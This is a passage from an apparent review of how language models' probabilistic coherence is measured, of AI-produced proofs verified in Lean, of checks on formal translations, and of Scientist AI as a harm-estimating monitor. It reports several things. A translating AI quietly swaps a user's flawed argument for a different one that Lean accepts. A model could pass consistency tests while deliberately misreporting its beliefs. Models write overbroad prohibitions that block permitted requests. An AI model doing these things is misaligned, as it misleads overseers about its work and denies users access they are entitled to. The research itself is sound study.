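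| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check may be more informative because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A model that passes one check may still fail another. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 was nearly perfect on negation but made some errors on conjunctions and disjunctions.

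Paleka and colleagues scored each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it, in a market where mistakes near 0 and 1 cost more. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failing. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is about 0.057. By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions.

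The researchers combined each forecaster's violations on all ten checks into a single score, which had a correlation with squared error of 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. A second way of scoring violations gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers acknowledge that part of this relationship comes from better models being better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting errors.

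Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to make them coherent. It became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and it didn't become reliably more accurate. If incoherence caused most of the error, removing it should make forecasts much more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news.

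| Repair | Violations | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | All removed | −2.8% |
| Have a language model reconcile the forecasts, without special training | All removed | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | 82–90% removed | −9.3% |

Without access to that reasoning, the trained model reduced the error by only 2.7%. Most of its advantage therefore came from the reasoning, and the most accurate repair wasn't the most coherent one. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about models that revise their predictions as data arrive. They found that incoherence could change a model's decisions, but that accuracy mostly determined how much harm this did. They treat incoherence as a warning sign rather than a final judgment on a model.

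### Betting against forecasts of stock returns

Checks on two or three probabilities at a time can miss conflicts that involve a larger set. Andrews and Sarkar therefore used the linear program based on de Finetti's theorem to calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against all of a model's answers together. They tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date between August and December 2025.

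The researchers gave each model a stock's returns for the previous 60 days, without the stock's name, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. They divided each return by the stock's standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually moves, and sorted the results into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can form 16 combinations, or 14 events without the empty combination and the one that covers everything. The researchers asked each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked.

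In one unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

- The return is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- The return is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- The return is between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the third event for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. Otherwise no ticket pays anything. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way, and at least one of the three probabilities must be off by at least that much.

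The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral's Small 3.2. Mistral's figure means that the worst of the 14 probabilities was off by at least 20 percentage points on average. Even GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (identical rankings would give 1).

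This correlation could have several causes besides a general link between coherence and knowledge. Incoherence itself adds error. Making the Mistral model's answers coherent would reduce its average squared error by at least 0.0028, about 15% of the gap between the most and least accurate models. Several of the models were also trained on data from after the sample period, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent.

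A forecaster can also be coherent without knowing anything about stocks. One that gave each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4 every day would be perfectly coherent, but its average squared error would be 0.2143 whatever happened, close to that of the least accurate model.

### Irrelevant remarks and separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B the questions. In one experiment, they added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a note about having had coffee that morning or about a phone battery at 70%. Most notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

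A number like this could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite both move towards 0.7, their total moves away from 1. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but adding other useful information, the company's name and a recent headline, made them much less coherent.

Asking all 14 questions in one session almost eliminated the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar result for three models on questions about politics, technology and other news. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were incoherent for almost every combination of model and type of check. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to about 3% for the smaller Gemma-4-31B.

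The models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they see the related questions together. Their answers may be no better, though, since a model that has already answered 0.7 can give a coherent answer to the opposite question by subtracting 0.7 from 1. Results may also conflict because researchers ask the questions differently. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events reliably.

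### Three ways to obtain a probability

The method used to extract probabilities from a model also affects how coherent the model looks. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared three methods using 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of probabilities that should each add up to 1.

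One method used Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The other two used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In the first-token method, the researchers measured how likely Qwen was to begin its reply with "yes" rather than "no". In the written method, they asked it to state the probabilities.

| Method | Average distance from a total of 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
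|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

The two Qwen methods used the same model and questions, but the first-token probabilities added up to too little on average and the written ones to too much. The written probabilities were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but when they were, the errors were larger.

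Li and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference between Jev and the first-token method. Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, but this noise would produce an average distance of only about 0.013. Confidence could also distort the comparison, because a model that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for small mismatches. They therefore compared the 253 pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities that the label applied, and found an average distance of 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Removing labels whose denial is a double negative, such as "not contradiction", widened the gap.

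They didn't test how much the answers would change if they reworded a question without using "not", so part of the violation may be sensitivity to wording. When they described the same event as "not X" and as "Y or Z", Jev's probabilities differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as in the negation test.

Jev also assigned too much probability, on average, to statements that a label applies to a text. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so these probabilities should average 1/3, but they averaged 0.380. This average doesn't show which individual answers were wrong.

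A violation may come from the measurement rather than from the model's beliefs, if it has any. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a violation shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, that the method misreports them, or both. They used two-step questions, such as where a film's director was born. Supplying the first answer, in this case the director's name, can't make such a question harder.

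When confidence was measured by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, the model was less confident on 31% of the questions after receiving the first answer. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since 16 samples give only a rough estimate. When the model stated its confidence in words, the figure was only 4.9%, mainly because it was almost certain of everything.

### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

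A model's stated probabilities may be coherent but bear little relation to how it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

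Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 are more likely to be ill than the other 80, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out. Unlike a coherence check, this test needs labels showing which patients were ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. The effect was largest for Llama, where taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average. For the other three, the reduction was 5% to 6%, and the average was clearly above zero only for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

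A model can show these gaps without hiding anything. For example, a model that rounded its stated probabilities to the nearest 10% would fail the test if its decisions depended on the unrounded values.

A second test measured whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the evidence was weaker in 6. In the remaining one, Llama on children with fever, the decisions violated the pattern. Models that did well on these two tests didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities.

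Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational decision-maker with the stated beliefs could have acted as the model did. A model could pass without relying on those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated one could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

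## Machine-checked results in practice and errors in what was checked

People can check a proof written by a model without knowing what the model believes. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and Lean certified the solutions. These are the strongest cases so far of a simple program checking the work of a far more capable system.

### The Unique Games proof

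On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns sets of statements that each link two unknown numbers so that either one determines the other, such as "x is 3 more than y" in arithmetic modulo 101. If all the statements can be true together, a program can find a solution quickly by trying each value for one unknown and working out the rest. This method fails if even a few statements conflict with the others, because an error from one carries into everything the program works out from it. Khot conjectured that, if each unknown has enough possible values, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even to tell sets where 99% of the statements can be true together from sets where at most 1% can.

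Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method called semidefinite programming. One such problem is dividing the dots of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

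The Unique Games proof and some of the other results came with Lean certificates. A day after the release, people had understood almost none of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper relies on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't rule out its approach. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof guarantees, and it pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

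Because there is a Lean certificate, these are mainly reasons to want a better paper, though normally they would be good reasons to suspect a mistake. To confirm what OpenAI proved, a reader can skip the argument and read the formal theorem and the definitions it depends on, such as that of NP-hardness. Those definitions need careful reading because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

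### Two Navier–Stokes theorems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains the fluid's internal friction (which depends on its viscosity ν), the push from differences in pressure, and an outside force f, such as stirring. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes this question as about 90 years old.

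The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements, labeled A to D. A proof of A or B would show that every smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in infinite space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in every direction (B). A proof of C or D would show that some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force have no smooth solution that lasts forever, in infinite space (C) or in a repeating pattern (D).

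In September, OpenAI proved C and D. OpenAI's Lean files for the proof, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, cover every positive viscosity, and their version of C rules out only solutions with bounded energy, as the Clay problem requires. The proof therefore appears to qualify for the prize, though Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a "controversial loophole", since many mathematicians regard the question without a force as the real one. The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest and would stay at rest without the force, so the example can't refute A.

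In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that a flow can also break down with no outside force. Terence Tao announced this and two other results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both groups had worked on the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Tao (2026) had called the pair's September results a remarkable achievement. Those results cover the Euler equations with a smooth force. All the results in the table have Lean versions.

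| Month in 2026 | Who proved that a flow can break down | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | Euler | No |
| September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Yes |
| November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | No |
| November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | No |

Zero is a permitted force, so a flow that breaks down without a force is also an example for C or D if it meets the other conditions, but an example for C or D may have a nonzero force. Someone who heard only that Lean had verified a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would have to read the statement to know which theorem it had verified.

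OpenAI's files run on Lean 4.34.0-rc2 with Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics, and anyone can repeat the check with two commands. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to formalize and verify it.

Tao ranks the November proofs by how far mathematicians have digested them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof still needs a professional write-up, but its strategy is clear. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument turns this into an exact one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the pair had not yet released the numerical calculation the proof depends on, so other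 people could follow the argument but not repeat that part of the check. Alpöge produced the third proof, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with an internal AI model. It is enormous and exists only in Lean, so mathematicians have to extract even the strategy from the code.

### The written proof and the checked proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in both ordinary mathematical language and Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two versions differ, so checking the Lean version does not verify the written one.

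They first illustrate the problem with a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorization and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance was evidence for the claim but not for the user's argument.

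The written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differ in a similar way. One written lemma states that controlling the first m + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control the first m derivatives of another function derived from it. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both arguments split the function into waves and add up their contributions. The contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/k³ with m + 4 derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with m + 5. The number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so both sums are finite and the written lemma looks correct too, but Lean has confirmed only the weaker version. The two versions also differ on a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where they reach different inequalities by different methods.

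The theorem is unaffected, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. But a mathematician who takes a lemma from the written paper may wrongly assume that Lean has checked it. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the translation process, in which the AI keeps revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem will do. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from that argument.

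### Credit and understanding

A Lean file doesn't show where the ideas in a proof came from. According to Willison, Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Clay problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts the pair had put into Codex. OpenAI replied that it had not seen their work or used any specific user data to solve the problem, but couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster credits the basic idea behind the pair's approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

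Rumours also affected work on Unique Games. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result before the AI proof appeared.

A certificate also doesn't show that anyone understands the proof. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medal winners, that describes solving problems as only a tool for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight". The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and named, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. A video can reveal that an author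 doesn't understand a proof, but it is a poor way to find a wrong step, so it doesn't replace a Lean check.

### Formal statements that miss the intended meaning

The theorem still holds if only the proofs differ, but if the formal statement differs from the intended one, the checker verifies the wrong statement.

A common cause is that every function in Lean must return a value for every permitted input. Dividing by zero gives 0, for example, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Bastounis and colleagues show how this can hide a mistake. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r be 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest number in a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes n equal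 to 0 and r equal to 1. Lean then accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, without warning that r is undefined in the original.

Errors are common even in collections that researchers have used for years. The miniF2F set, which dates from 2021 and is now a standard test for AI provers, contains 488 mathematics problems, each in both English and Lean. In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the two versions of more than half the problems. Some were simplifications rather than outright mistakes. After they corrected the set, the best combination of a translating model and a proving model solved about 70% of the problems starting from the English, up from about 40%.

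Automatic translation of whole books has produced worse results. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. It claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who found a fatal error in every one of those statements he checked and put the true figure at 0%. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the system had formalized about 60% of the results in a book on algebraic geometry, but that those were exactly the results already in Mathlib. These are two people's findings on parts of the collection. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, mostly by asking other AI models.

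Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their proof uses definitions such as "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution". Deciding whether such an n exists can be even harder than deciding whether a program ever stops, so a translator can't always tell whether the definition makes sense. But it could write the existence of n as an explicit condition, and treat any claim that depends on n as unproved until someone proves the condition. The limit would then affect completeness but not soundness, as with Gödel's and Turing's theorems.

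### Prohibitions that block too much

A translator can also change a sentence's meaning by taking it out of context. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how often this happens in rules about who may use which documents and services. They studied a design in which a trained model decides each request, but a small fixed program refuses any request on a list of prohibitions. Engineers can prove that the program enforces the list, but somebody has to write the list from the organization's policy.

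Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati gave three Claude models the English text of five public policies, without the formal rules, and asked each model separately to write the prohibitions as logical clauses. The models produced 109 clauses from sentences that state an explicit restriction, typically "only X may do Y". A fixed program then checked each clause against every possible request (794,250 for the largest policy). It found 63 of the 109 clauses (58%) unsound, meaning that each blocked at least one request that the policy's formal rules allow.

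| Who wrote the clauses | Unsound clauses | Allowed requests blocked, E-Document policy | Allowed requests blocked, Workforce policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| One of the researchers | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |

The two right-hand columns show the effect of using each writer's full list unchecked. The person did no better than the models, and for 15 sentences, every writer who translated them wrote an unsound clause.

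Most of the errors came from applying the word "only" too broadly. A policy allows a request if any of its rules does, and "only" in a policy document usually applies just to the section it appears in. For example, under one E-Document rule, only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices. A later rule lets auditors read invoices too, so a clause that blocks everyone outside sales also blocks the auditors. Across the unsound clauses, another rule allowed 97% of the wrongly blocked requests. Limiting each clause to the organization named in the section heading would have repaired only 11 of 79 unsound clauses, because the conflicting rule was often in the same organization's section.

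A clause can also fail by blocking nothing. Of the 113 clauses the models wrote, 12 matched no possible request. One sentence restricted "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a clause never blocks an allowed request, so it passes the first test automatically. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore recommend a second test, which checks that each clause blocks at least one request.

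Spot checks are a poor substitute for checking every request. If a clause wrongly blocks 400 out of 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 51% chance of missing all of them. The full check of 55 clauses took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop.

All the explicit restrictions came from two of the five policies, so the 58% is not an estimate for policies in general. The study also assumes the formal rules are correct. If the organization wanted only the sales department to see invoices, the clause would be right and the auditors' rule wrong. As with the library statements, the check finds a conflict but can't identify which side to change.

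### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division has used logic on access policies for years. Its Zelkova system, which Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati mention, turns these policies into formulas and uses a solver to compare what they permit. Programmers write such policies in a formal language from the start. Automated Reasoning checks, a service that Amazon made generally available in August 2025, starts from ordinary documents instead, such as a staff handbook, and tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with them. It works as follows:

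1. A language model reads the document and proposes a list of variables and logical rules.
2. The customer reviews the rules, corrects them and tries them on sample questions.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into premises and claims about the variables.
4. A solver tests whether the claims follow from the rules and premises.

Suppose a handbook states that full-time employees with at least a year of service can take parental leave. The variables might be "full-time", "years of service" and "can take leave". If an employee says they have worked full-time for two years, the solver finds the chatbot's answer valid if it is that they can take leave, and invalid if it is that they can't. If the employee doesn't mention working full-time, either answer is consistent with the rules but neither follows from them, and the service reports this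 as a separate result. It also reports when the premises or rules contradict each other.

The example also shows how a translation can go wrong. The handbook's sentence gives one way to qualify for leave. If the model translated it as the only way, the solver would correctly derive that part-time employees can't take leave, even if they qualify under a rule on another page of the handbook.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case rather than an average. Its researchers reported in 2025 that the approach was more than 99% sound on their benchmarks, meaning that it very rarely accepted an invalid answer. They achieved this partly by translating each answer several times and checking that the translations were logically equivalent. This is useful evidence that few wrong answers are accepted once the rules are right, although it comes from the company that sells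 the service. It doesn't show how many correct answers the service fails to confirm, or how often customers approve rules that misrepresent their own documents. The access-control study suggests that customers could approve such rules often.

### Remedies

Checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. Adding an independent checker reduces this risk because a false proof would have to pass two programs written by different people. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files include instructions for checking them with Comparator, a separate tool that compares the theorem in the proof with a reference statement and checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. This prevents a generator from substituting an easier theorem, but it doesn't detect errors in the reference statement.

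In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the original statement translates the formal version back into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original to look for errors. This would catch a translation that had replaced "odd numbers" with "prime numbers", one of the examples Bastounis and colleagues give. They object that the second translation can also be unfaithful, so someone has to check it too. Back-translation is least reliable where the formal language has hidden conventions. A model might translate Lean's function for the smallest member of a set as "the smallest member", and the comparison wouldn't reveal that the function returns 0 for an empty set.

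Testing the formal statement directly avoids having to translate it back into ordinary language. For a policy with a limited number of possible requests, a program can try every one, as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati did. In mathematics, people can prove simple facts that ought to follow from a definition and confirm that at least one object satisfies a theorem's conditions. Trying to prove that some number is not the sum of two natural numbers would soon have exposed the bad definition of n. These tests find only the errors that someone thinks to look for.

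The last safeguard is a person who knows what the statement is supposed to mean and reads it along with its definitions. This works better when there is less to read. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. An expert can check that line in a minute, and Lean checks the rest. A library of 45,000 translated declarations, or a company handbook that changes every few months, needs far more of this reading, and often nobody has time to do it.

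## Safety designs built on consistency and formal checking

Nobody has written a formal statement of what makes an AI's action harmless that an expert could read in a minute, as they can the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two families of safety design handle this differently. Scientist AI uses an ordinary-language description of harm and a trained network that estimates how likely an action is to cause it. "Provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" designs use a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, and let an AI act only if there is a proof that nothing forbidden will happen.

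### How Scientist AI began

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio develops Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The idea began with his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, which proposed an AI that produces theories to explain data but has no goals and takes no actions. A neural network would estimate each theory's posterior, the probability that the theory is true given the data. People could also use the system to vet other AIs' actions, rejecting any whose estimated probability of major harm exceeded a small threshold.

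Many theories can fit the same data, and Bengio worried that ordinary training would settle on just one of them. His follow-up post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests giving theories that take fewer symbols to write a higher starting probability, then adjusting for how well each explains the data. Several theories can still be plausible after that, such as three theories about a new chemical process.

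| Theory | Probability that it is true | Probability of disaster if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |

The total risk is 1.37%, so a threshold of 1% would block the process. A network without theory C would put the risk at 0.17%, and the same threshold would allow the process. The network's probabilities would still be coherent, so no Dutch book would expose the mistake. Bengio considers missing theories the most serious danger, because sampling theories from the network won't reveal one to which it gives almost no probability. He suggests searching with a second, more exploratory generator and including every theory in the scientific literature among the candidates, so that the system could miss only theories that people have also missed.

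### Separating what people said from what is true

Text from the internet contains many false claims, and an ordinary language model learns to imitate them. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a "truthification pipeline" that would rewrite the training data as statements that are all true. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would appear as facts. Everything else would become a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the false claim "The Earth is flat" would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth is flat.

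The trained network, called the Predictor, then has to explain these records. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the possible explanations for someone's claim X to include the statement "X is true". This is a hidden statement, one whose truth the data don't record. Other hidden statements might be that the person was joking or had something to sell. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, but the Predictor could learn more about the people who make it without becoming more likely to treat it as true.

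A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes which hidden statements to consider, and the Predictor gives them probabilities. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the Explainer proposes "the trial was properly randomized". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.7. It gives the drug a 0.9 chance of working if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. The drug's overall chance of working is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the Predictor's direct answer to the original question is 0.9, a fixed program can detect the conflict, but it can't determine which answer is closer to the truth.

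Users would ask questions in the form reserved for facts, to get the Predictor's own estimate instead of what a person would say. Contrast-consistent search had a similar aim, but it had to look for truth among unlabelled numbers inside a model. Hidden statements are already in English, but Bengio says he can't completely rule out that their meaning could drift during training. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "most experts would say X", which differs only where experts are wrong.

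Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning would fit the data badly, because it would have to agree with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions from many sources. They treat this as an assumption to test. Farquhar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt it, arguing that the beliefs of many different groups might all pass the same consistency tests.

### Richardson's measure of inconsistency

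Bengio and colleagues say that removing inconsistencies drives the training, and cite a way of measuring them from Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) introduced these graphs, which are networks of variables whose arrows carry probabilities. Unlike in most such networks, the probabilities may contradict each other.

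To measure the inconsistency, take a single coherent set of probabilities, μ, that covers every variable. Calculate how far it diverges from each stated belief, multiply each divergence by the confidence placed in that belief, and add up the results. The inconsistency is the smallest total that any choice of μ can achieve:

inconsistency = minimum over μ of β₁D(μ‖p₁) + β₂D(μ‖p₂) + …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the stated beliefs and β₁ and β₂ are the confidences. D is relative entropy, a standard measure of divergence. If μ gives a yes-or-no statement probability m and a source gives it p, then

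D = m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p)).

Suppose one weather service gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, and we have confidence 1 in each. The best compromise is 0.75. It diverges by 0.092 from the first forecast and 0.131 from the second, for a total inconsistency of 0.223.

| First forecast | Confidence in it | Second forecast | Confidence in it | Best compromise | Inconsistency |
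|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.305 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | infinite |

Two services that agree have an inconsistency of zero even if both are wrong. The measure also doesn't determine which belief should change, since the conflict disappears if either service adopts the other's forecast. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a network that classifies pictures. If a picture has the label "cat" but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.2, the inconsistency is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Changing the network to remove this inconsistency is ordinary training, changing the label is prediction, and changing the picture until the network classifies it as a cat produces an adversarial example, an input altered to get a chosen answer.

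Scientist AI would keep the data fixed and change only the network. It differs from the experiments in which consistency was the only training signal, because the data serve as labels. Richardson proves that with complete confidence in labelled data, minimizing inconsistency is the same as minimizing the standard loss for training a classifier. The data therefore tie the method to the world, but how strongly depends on the subject. Many measurements bear on the shape of the Earth, while the only evidence of people's intentions is often what they and others have said.

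Removing an inconsistency can also destroy information. In an example from *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, two beliefs conflict because they use different definitions of "gun". A compromise between their probabilities would lose what was right in both, and looking up the law would be more useful.

Samiei and colleagues note that calculating the measure is NP-hard in general, so no known program can do it quickly in every case. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) gives a polynomial-time method for networks of bounded treewidth, which roughly means that the connections resemble a branching tree. Training can also work on a few beliefs at a time, but Samiei and colleagues point out that this can miss some conflicts and create new ones elsewhere.

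| Part of Scientist AI | What a fixed program can check | What depends on trained networks or people |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging the data | Whether a proof is valid or a program gives the stated output | Whether a passage reports a measurement or an opinion |
| Explanations | Whether the probabilities combine correctly | Whether the right explanation is on the list, and how likely it is |
| Inconsistency | The score for small or simply connected sets | How much confidence each source deserves |
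| Blocking harmful outputs | Whether the estimated risk is below the threshold | The estimate itself, and what counts as harm |

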